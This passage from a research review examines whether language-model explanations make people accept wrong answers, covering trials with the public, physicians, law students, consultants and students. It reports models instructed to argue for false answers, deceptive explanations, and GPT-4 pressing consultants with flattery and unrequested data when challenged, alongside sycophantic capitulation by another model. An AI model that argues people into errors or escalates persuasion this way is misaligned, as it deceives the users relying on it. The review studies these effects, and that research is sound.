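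Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which mattered more. As described earlier, Jones and colleagues found that feedback made always-wrong models much less persuasive, which suggests that feedback can help by itself. But people who get feedback can soon learn to distrust a model that is always wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right or wrong at random, so participants could infer little from an error on one puzzle about the next, and had to check each answer.

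They could do this because the puzzles are short and self-contained. Anyone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add the prices and see that the total is $1.20, but the client in the limitation example has no similar way to check.

### Arguments written to mislead

Some experiments test how convincing a false argument can be by telling a model to argue for a wrong answer. For *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans, most of whom took a quiz of ten questions with two options each. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong option on each question.

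Claude was significantly better than human persuaders, who could earn a £10 bonus for succeeding, at steering quiz takers towards both right and wrong answers. Compared with working alone, Claude's help made quiz takers more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for a wrong one. The researchers had made up some of the wrong options, such as the "Shiamesh" in a question asking whether the Incan or Shiamesh civilisation had no written language.

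The result fits the worry that the skill in arguing that helps a model teach also helps it mislead. It does not show how much the arguments added, because no participant received Claude's answer without one. The quiz takers also knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, whereas someone who consults an ordinary chatbot usually expects it to try to be right.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing comparison between wrong answers with and without an explanation. People judged news headlines with the help of an AI system that sometimes labelled them wrongly. A deceptive explanation changed people's beliefs more than the wrong label alone did, and more than an honest explanation did. This is the most direct evidence that an argument can mislead people more than the wrong answer alone. The effect was weaker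 when the explanation was logically invalid, which suggests that readers notice some bad steps. A valid argument from a false premise, like the one in the limitation example, has no invalid step for them to notice.

As in Jones and colleagues' experiments, the instruction to deceive probably makes the effect larger than it would be for unprompted mistakes. Danry and colleagues therefore show that the effect can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

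### Length, wording and confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, which researchers can estimate from the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated how accurate it was. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

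Steyvers and colleagues then adjusted the explanations so that their wording better reflected the model's confidence. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only where the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If a model assigns high confidence to the false claim that six years run from discovery, wording that reflects that confidence will make the mistake more convincing.

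The length of an explanation may matter less than what the extra words contain. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the summaries had a limit of 250 words and the full traces could be much longer. People accepted more right answers with the trace than with the summary (75.0% against 66.0%) and slightly more wrong ones (54.0% against 51.0%), though both differences could be due to chance. In the paper's calculus example, the model works through a proof partway through the trace to check whether a shortcut it has used is always valid. The summary is tidier but only states that the shortcut applies, so its readers don't see the passage that would have been most useful for checking the argument.

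In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, people seemed to follow extremely persuasive explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, less than neutral ones. They also took much longer to decide when given the persuasive explanations. A developer who looks only for pushy wording could therefore miss the explanations that readers are more likely to follow. About 23% of the participants who received persuasive explanations did better than the model alone, compared with about 31% of those who received a neutral explanation or none, though this difference was not statistically significant.

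### Arguments for and against

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 participants check factual claims with either a language model's explanations or search results. People who read the explanations were faster than those who used search results and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. As a possible remedy, the researchers also tested explanations of both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. These reduced overreliance, but did not make people significantly more accurate than search results did.

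Palod and colleagues tested a similar format on answers that readers could not look up, and compare it to peer review, in which an editor weighs the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers identify. People who saw both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, compared with 58.0% of people who saw a one-sided explanation. No other two groups in the experiment differed as much in how often they accepted wrong answers, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. People who saw both sides also accepted fewer of the right answers (67.7% against 74.0%).

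The format might help because it is difficult to write a good case against a right answer. In the calculus example, the model's answer is correct, and the case against it lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as mishandling a substitution, but never identifies one in the solution. A reader could reasonably take this as a sign that the answer is right. If the case against a wrong answer tends to point to an actual mistake, readers can use the difference to help judge whether an answer is correct. Palod and colleagues did not test this explanation, which assumes that the model can find its own mistake when asked.

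In the limitation example, a model asked for reasons to doubt its advice might mention that time in contract cases usually runs from the breach, which would point the client to the error. But if the advice were correct, the model might raise section 14A or deliberate concealment as objections. Both are real rules, and a client who does not know when they apply could reject good advice because of them.

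### Sources and warnings

Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This is a plausible reason why sources and explanations could have opposite effects on how much people rely on wrong answers. Sources will help less when the reader needs expertise to interpret them, as the client does with section 5 of the Limitation Act.

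Evidence may also limit the harm that explanations do. In *Show Me the Evidence* (2026; reprinted in Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026), Warren, Sun and colleagues studied how people use evidence and explanations to check a model's verdicts on factual claims. Explanations do not appear to have increased overreliance in that study, probably because participants could compare them with the evidence, while Palod and colleagues' participants had only the model's text.

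Many chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. In Blanchard and colleagues' review, such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures that organisations could easily adopt. One study they discuss made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things a warning might change: whether people suspect an error, whether they check for it, and whether they still rely on the answer. A person who agrees that chatbots make mistakes may still not know which sentence to check. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, improving both error detection and reliance in three kinds of task.

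### Why the findings differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Advice | Share wrong | Comparison group | What users could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Answers to exam problems | Half | Same answers, no explanation | The working, with difficulty |
| Marusich and colleagues | Predictions about people | A quarter to a third | Same predictions, no explanation | The facts, but not the outcome |
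| Shaw and Nave | Answers to trick puzzles | About half | No chatbot | The whole answer |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Quiz answers | Set at random for each question | Human persuader, or nobody | Only what they already knew |

#### The comparison group

The two highest-profile experiments, by Shaw and Nave and by Schoenegger and colleagues, compare people who had a model's help with people who did not, so they measure the combined effect of a wrong answer and the argument for it. Other experiments isolate the argument's effect by comparing an answer with an explanation to the answer alone, and their results are less uniform. Danry and colleagues found a clear effect for deceptive explanations, and Kim and colleagues found that ordinary explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. Marusich and colleagues' results suggest a similar effect but depend on an unplanned analysis. Palod and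 colleagues found at most a small effect.

Shaw told PsyPost that showing people an AI answer is different from letting them decide whether to ask for one. People who choose to ask may already be unsure or unwilling to work the problem out, so they might follow more of the AI's answers than people who are shown them unasked. Making the advice optional is more realistic, but it makes the percentage of wrong answers followed harder to compare with other experiments.

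#### The ability to check

Palod and colleagues cite *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), in which Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people decide only when the explanations let them verify the answer. This could account for much of the disagreement. Even a weak reader can test some steps of a mathematical solution, and all the explanations in Palod and colleagues' experiment were associated with higher discrimination. Discrimination seems to have fallen when readers were given an explanation of why a student would probably pass, which contains almost nothing they can test.

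For the client, the limitation example is closer to the second case, but a solicitor who knows the rule could check it easily. Experiments with the public cannot show how much that knowledge protects people in practice, so experiments with professionals are necessary.

#### The share of wrong advice

Researchers often make half the advice wrong because it saves money. If each person sees eight problems, collecting 100 judgements of wrong answers takes 25 people when half the answers are wrong, but 250 when one in twenty is wrong. However, the share of wrong answers also affects which explanation looks best. The next table applies Palod and colleagues' acceptance rates to 1,000 answers from a less accurate model and 1,000 from a more accurate one.

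| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500 of 1,000 answers wrong** | | | |
| One-sided explanation | 290 | 130 | 420 |
| Arguments for and against | 235 | 162 | 397 |
| **50 of 1,000 answers wrong** | | | |
| One-sided explanation | 29 | 247 | 276 |
| Arguments for and against | 23 | 307 | 330 |

People using the less accurate model make fewer mistakes overall when they see both sides. The one-sided explanation leads to fewer mistakes with the more accurate model, because many more of its answers are right and should be accepted. The two formats lead to the same number of mistakes when about 36% of the answers are wrong.

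These projections are rough because the original percentages are uncertain and people would probably trust a more accurate model more. Over time they might also stop reading the arguments against its answers. None of the experiments described here tested people on a model with an error rate as low as 5%, although that is closer to the error rate of a model an institution would consider using.

The total also doesn't reflect how much harm each mistake does. With the more accurate model, showing both sides leads people to accept about 6 fewer wrong answers and reject about 60 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about eleven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is probably not the case for a student checking homework. The client in the limitation example might have to pay for an hour of a solicitor's time after rejecting good advice,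 but could lose the whole claim after accepting bad advice.

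## Experiments with physicians, lawyers and consultants

Professionals often ask models about things they don't know, and they may then be little better able to judge the answer than the client in the limitation example. Most experiments on how much expertise protects people from flawed reasoning come from medicine.

### Physicians who received planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a summer 2025 experiment in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and the physicians could also use ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations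 for three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set containing errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second group in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered reasoning scores on the affected cases by about 28 points and correct first diagnoses by about 37. The training did not fully protect physicians from the errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

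The trial also had no group working without the model. Physicians who received error-free recommendations may have got some diagnoses right only because the model supplied them, so part of the gap may reflect help that the others missed rather than harm from the errors. An earlier simulated study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it. The errors in the trial therefore probably did some harm. The Pakistani trial cannot show how much of that harm came from the model's arguments, because no physician saw a wrong diagnosis without an accompanying argument.

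#### A trial with a newer model

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used ChatGPT-5.1 and a similar design, with 72 AI-trained physicians and errors planted in three of six cases. This time all the physicians received the errors. Half of them also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

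This result is better than general warnings have usually achieved, perhaps because a red light shows the physician which recommendation to check. But the researchers introduced the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so either could be responsible. They also planted the errors. If ChatGPT-5.1 makes an error that wasn't planted, three other models may well make the same one, and the physician would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

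The researchers chose the errors, so their use of a newer model provides little evidence about whether newer models mislead physicians less. The results do suggest that physicians working with a newer model still benefit from being told where to look.

### Trials in which AI improved diagnosis

Experiments with planted errors show what happens when advice is wrong half the time. Trials with a model's unaltered output better show its overall effect on professional decisions, and most of the recent trials have had favourable results.

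The early results were disappointing. The trial mentioned earlier, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared physicians who had GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. The 50 participants had an hour for up to six cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points above the group without it.

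Later trials found clearer benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved diagnosis as either a first or a second opinion. Physicians with a model did not automatically do better than the model alone in either trial, another sign that they sometimes turn down good advice.

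#### Explanations for radiologists

Most medical trials do not compare a diagnosis accompanied by an argument with the same diagnosis alone. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) came close to doing so in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 American radiologists, with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience, and gave each of them 20 cases with scans. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's output, with its errors left in, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

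Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. The next table shows how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched the model's. For radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses, a match means agreement with the model's first choice.

| Format | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, flawed explanation | Wrong diagnosis, flawed explanation |
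|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

An experiment with radiologists provides some of the best evidence against the worry that arguments mislead experts. Radiologists who read a full argument for a wrong diagnosis accepted it about as often as those who saw little more than the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues think the argument's steps gave the radiologists something to check against their own knowledge.

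Some of the step-by-step format's 7.2-point advantage came from better answers, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format. Another, limited to cases where all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, found no significant advantage, but it left out cases where the model's help could have mattered most. The figures for wrong diagnoses rest on few cases, only four in the step-by-step group. The "single diagnosis" output averaged 63 words, so some radiologists in that group may have read a brief argument too.

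Radiologists followed 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with flawed step-by-step reasoning, so they either missed the flaws or decided the flaws didn't matter.

The list of five did worst, although it looks like the format most likely to make someone reconsider. Offering alternatives seems to help little unless the reader also gets reasons to doubt the first option. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete, which may discourage physicians from considering anything not on it.

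#### Citations that seem to support the answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether citations help specialists. They built a system on Llama-4 Scout that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

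The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered the questions without the system, so some of the corrections might have come from a second look, but the gain is large and 37 of the 46 physicians improved.

Whether the physicians thought a source supported the system's answer made a great difference to what they did next.

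| | At least one source seemed to support the answer | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: physician switched | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who had the right answer abandoned it in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support the system's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where no source seemed to.

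Relying on support in the sources was reasonable, because the system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians saw such support and on 65.8% of the rest. But that support also made the remaining errors much harder to reject. The client in the limitation example is in the same position after looking up section 5 and finding the six years confirmed.

These figures can't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind. Physicians who were already half convinced of an answer may have judged its source more generously, despite instructions to assess the two separately. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions. A trial that randomly attached strong or weak sources to the same wrong answers would show whether source quality affects physicians' decisions.

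### Members of the public who ask for medical advice

A large British trial suggests that when people without medical training do badly with a chatbot, another problem can matter more than the chatbot's persuasiveness.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults everyday medical scenarios. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old.

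When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. All the groups chose the right kind of care in roughly 43% of cases.

The transcripts show that information was lost both during the conversations and after them. When talking to participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of cases, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when they read the scenario themselves. Many participants had not told them enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the relevant information, and participants supplied more later in only 7 of those. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition about 34 percentage points less often than the conversations did, because participants left out a relevant condition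 that the model had mentioned.

The first loss occurs when participants fail to convey information to the model, and the second when they fail to use its answers. Neither requires a convincing wrong argument, though persuasion may have contributed to the second. The models mentioned about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One participant trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

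The model's advice could also depend on small differences in wording. Two people sent it very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room. The second reply was an ordinary error, but someone with no medical knowledge had little reason to question it.

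More persuasive explanations would not help a user who leaves out the decisive symptom. A model that asked better questions might help, but its mistakes could also become more believable, because advice that follows a careful interview seems to take everything into account.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 300 people evaluate written answers to real patients' questions without talking to the model. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform and the others from a language model. Four physicians had already rated the model's answers for accuracy. Participants could not tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They found the model answers that the physicians had rated low in accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they were about as likely to follow them.

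This is closer to people being convinced by something wrong, but "low accuracy" was a broad label. The physicians could rate an answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and three "maybes" put an answer in the low group even if none of them rated it inaccurate. The comparison also favors the model because the doctors' replies were sometimes carelessly written. One, about taping an athlete's fingers, contains several typing errors. The answers averaged only 40 to 47 words, too short for much of an argument. What people say they would do may also differ from what they do when they are ill.

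### Law students with a reasoning model and a search tool

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested two newer kinds of tool in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, while Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. In the experiment, 127 law students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota completed six tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing a legal memo or emailing a client. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Michigan Law, 2025).

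Both o1-preview and Vincent significantly improved the students' work. The news aggregator Best of AI reports quality gains of 10% to 28% for o1-preview, and productivity gains of 34% to 140% for o1-preview and 38% to 115% for Vincent. The tools helped less with transactional work, and their accuracy in legal research was inconsistent.

Vincent and o1-preview differed most in how much they made up. According to vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), work done with Vincent contained far less invented material than work done with o1-preview, and also less than the students' unaided work. vLex sells Vincent and had an interest in publicising the result, but it is plausible because a tool with access to real cases is less likely to invent them. Such access would not prevent the subtler failure that researchers found in other legal research tools, where a cited case is real but does not support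 the claim.

o1-preview is more relevant to the argument about better reasoning because it improved the work overall but produced more fabrications than the retrieval tool. A mark for overall quality can hide those fabrications. A memo may be better organised and more thorough than the student could have written alone, and still cite a case that doesn't exist, for which a court could sanction the lawyer who files it.

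The trial measured average performance and was not designed to measure whether participants accepted wrong advice. Law students also have less experience than the lawyers who would normally review their work. A supervising partner might catch more of the invented material, or might check less carefully because the memo is well written. o1-preview came out in September 2024, so how often it invented material is weak evidence about current models.

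### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

People often start checking a model's answer by questioning the model itself. A consultant who doubts a recommendation asks how the model reached it. If the recommendation is wrong, the reply may correct the mistake or give a more persuasive argument for it.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks that look no harder but that it gets wrong. Consultants using GPT-4 worked faster and better on tasks inside the frontier. On a task chosen to lie outside it, those using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than colleagues working without the model, according to the 2023 working paper.

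Unlike the Pakistani trial, that comparison included an unaided group, so the harm is clear. The finding about GPT-4's abilities is dated, since a current model might solve the same task. But it is still hard to know which tasks lie outside the frontier, and consultants who had seen the model do well on similar work had no obvious reason to suspect this task.

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues), several of the same researchers later examined what happened when consultants questioned the model's output. The consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they challenged its recommendation, GPT-4 usually kept its conclusion and gave more arguments for it. Walsh summarises the study for MIT Sloan in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

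#### How the researchers identified persuasion

The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and sorted the tactics in GPT-4's replies into the three classical categories of rhetoric. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included apologising for an error while treating it as minor, and showing calculations. Appeals to logic (logos) included data comparisons and precise-looking figures. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included agreeing with the user's comments and writing "we", as though the two were partners. They report that the model's tactics escalated as consultants kept pressing it, from more statistics to apologies and flattery, and then to a wider mix of all three categories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model flooded users with data and analyses they had not asked for.

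Press accounts give different numbers of participants. Walsh reports 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. Walsh describes the 72 as people who tried to validate GPT-4's output, so they could be a subset of the 244. If so, the smaller number is the relevant one for claims about what happens when people challenge the model.

#### Whether the arguments changed decisions

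The coding records the tactics in GPT-4's replies but doesn't measure whether they persuaded anyone. It also doesn't distinguish good defences from bad ones. If a consultant wrongly challenged a correct figure, a useful reply would show the calculation again and cite the data, which would count as ethos and logos.

To show that the extra argument changed decisions, the researchers would have needed to vary it. For example, they could have let every consultant challenge the same wrong recommendation, then given some of them new arguments and others only a restatement of the conclusion. The published summaries describe no such comparison. Randazzo says that the person ends up persuaded or "beaten down enough" to accept the output, which is a reasonable reading of the transcripts but not a measured effect. The 19-point drop in the earlier experiment doesn't show the effect either, because it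 compares people who had GPT-4 with people who didn't, regardless of whether those who had it challenged its output.

The education writer Stephen Downes also objects that the model, OpenAI's GPT-4, dates from 2023, and he is not sure that the task had a correct answer. If it did not, GPT-4 may have been defending a position as reasonable as the consultant's. He points out that a business student might do the same with a professor.

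Other models of that period had the opposite fault. Claude 1.3, as described earlier, wrongly admitted to mistakes on nearly every question when users challenged it. Challenging a model in the chat is therefore a poor test of its answer, because the model may defend a wrong answer or give up a right one. Newer models may do either more or less often. The advice Walsh reports, to check facts outside the conversation, is sensible in both cases.

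### Checking less when advice is usually right

A busy professional may accept a recommendation without reading the argument for it, in which case the quality of the argument hardly matters. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. A related problem is complacency, in which people stop checking because the system has usually been right.

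*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. It also cites a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, centred on clinical decision support, which found that relying too heavily on automated advice could lead people to adopt wrong judgements. This over-reliance also grows as advice becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Legal and medical arguments are often hard to verify, so it is risky to depend on people's vigilance to catch flaws in them.

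#### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check a system's output less when the system is better, improving it could make their joint decisions worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out this argument in a formal model and tests it on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. The recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability, and the data came from an international test of adult skills (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). Some recruiters received algorithmic recommendations of higher or lower quality.

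Recruiters with a better AI did worse than those with a weaker one, according to Big Think. They spent less time on each résumé, tended to follow its recommendations blindly, and did not improve with practice. Those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and got better at using it.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose a check costs £20 of a professional's time and catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs £500. Checking is worthwhile if

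error rate × 0.8 × £500 > £20

which is true when the system is wrong more than 5% of the time. At an error rate of 10%, the professional checks everything, and two errors in every 100 decisions get through. At 4%, checking no longer pays. The professional stops, and all four errors get through. The better system has doubled the number of uncaught errors.

The professional is still better off, because the average cost per decision falls from £30 (£20 for the check and £10 for uncaught errors) to £20. Whether anyone should object depends on who pays for the errors. If a patient or client bears the £500 cost of an error while the professional saves the £20 cost of a check, the professional has a reason to stop checking long before stopping is in the patient's or client's interest. In the accepted-errors model, acceptance of wrong advice has risen from 20% to 100%, although that advice is no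 more persuasive than before.

The recruiter study is direct evidence that system quality can affect effort, but it is a single experiment on a task recruiters do not normally do, estimating mathematical ability from a résumé. The recruiters may also have had little confidence in their own judgement. The study is better evidence about attention than about reasoning, because recruiters who blindly follow a recommendation have not been convinced by an argument for it.

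#### Experience and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
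|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestion was wrong, experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. When the suggestion was right, the three experience groups were almost equally accurate. A hospital whose system is nearly always right would therefore see little difference in accuracy between its senior and junior radiologists until the system made a mistake.

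The experiment can't show that the first 10 mammograms caused the trust, because every radiologist saw them. The suggestions also came without written arguments. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent text would make automation bias worse, but that none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. Spitzer and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their radiologists rejected most of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning.

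#### Rates that look reassuring

Studies of pathologists report much lower rates of automation bias, partly because they count it differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, correcting a wrong judgement in 29 cases and abandoning a right one in 38. The study divides those 38 cases by all 560 assessments to get an automation bias rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make automation bias more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

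*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an even lower figure of 0.2%. In its randomised trial, AI assistance clearly improved accuracy, and pathologists did worse because they adopted a wrong AI output in only 12 observations.

Both percentages include the cases in which the AI was right. They are a fair measure of how often harm occurs in use, and 0.2% is a very good result, but they don't measure how often people accept wrong advice. A rate of 0.2% could mean that pathologists rejected nearly all the AI's errors, or that the AI made very few errors and pathologists accepted most of them. In the second case, the system would become dangerous if its error rate rose, for instance at a hospital with different equipment.

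Evidence from actual clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians were copying a language model's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the clinical notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's assessments. They also found no significant differences between the two groups in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans.

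This is good evidence that the chatbot did not change how physicians generally worked. But a physician who accepted one wrong assessment in fifty would still write notes that looked like everyone else's. Finding that error would require comparing individual notes with what the patient actually had.

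## Studies of students taught by models that err

Students who ask a model for an explanation usually know too little to judge it, unlike physicians who consult one, who already know a good deal of medicine. A wrong explanation can harm even students who hand in the right answer, because they may use the false idea in later work.

### A false rule that gives the right answer

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to solve this equation:

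(x − 2)(x − 3) = 0

The chatbot tells the student that when two brackets multiply to give a number, each bracket can be set equal to that number. For (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, this gives x − 2 = 0 or x − 3 = 0, so x is 2 or 3. Both solutions are correct, but the rule is false. It works here only because the number is zero, and a product can be zero only if one of its factors is zero.

Some weeks later, the student has to find x for a rectangle with sides x − 1 and x − 4 and an area of 10. They write (x − 1)(x − 4) = 10, set each bracket equal to 10, and get x = 11 or x = 14. The right method is to multiply out the brackets and subtract 10 from both sides, which gives x² − 5x − 6 = 0, which factors as (x − 6)(x + 1) = 0. Lengths can't be negative, so x is 6 and the sides are 5 and 2.

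Unlike the client in the limitation example, the student can easily find the mistake by substituting 11 for x, which gives sides of 10 and 7 and an area of 70. But the rule worked last time, so the student may see no reason to check.

A teacher who marks only final answers would not notice the false rule in the first problem, and an AI tutor might miss it too. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studies AI tutors' failure to notice flawed reasoning when a student's answer is correct.

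*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), which examines a model's feedback on statistics exams, separates errors that students notice from errors that convince them. A student who enters €0.30 and is told that the answer should have been 30 cents loses some time but will probably realise that they were right. A convincing wrong explanation can "silently" give students a false concept. The paper assumes that such explanations do more lasting harm, but it did not measure this.

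### Algebra hints with the errors removed

Early experiments on AI tutoring kept the model's errors away from learners. For the pilot study *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2023), two Berkeley researchers asked the December 2022 version of ChatGPT for worked solutions to 40 algebra problems. Twelve solutions (30%) were wrong, so they dropped those problems. They then gave 77 online workers either ChatGPT's solutions or hints from human tutors. The workers learned more from the human hints, but one of the two groups given ChatGPT's solutions had scored 80% before the lesson and had little room to improve.

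The same researchers ran a larger experiment with 274 online workers, adding statistics problems and a group without hints. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), test scores rose by 17.0 percentage points with ChatGPT's hints, 11.6 with human hints and 1.9 with none. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and the human ones was not statistically significant. ChatGPT made mistakes on 32% of the 75 problems, but the researchers again removed the faulty hints, so the experiment measured only the effect of correct ones.

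Every faulty hint in the larger experiment had a wrong final answer as well as wrong working, so anyone with an answer key could have caught them all, unlike the false rule about brackets. Pardos and Bhandari also had ChatGPT answer each question ten times and took the most common answer, which cut the error rate to 2% or less in algebra and to 13% in statistics.

### Errors that learners saw

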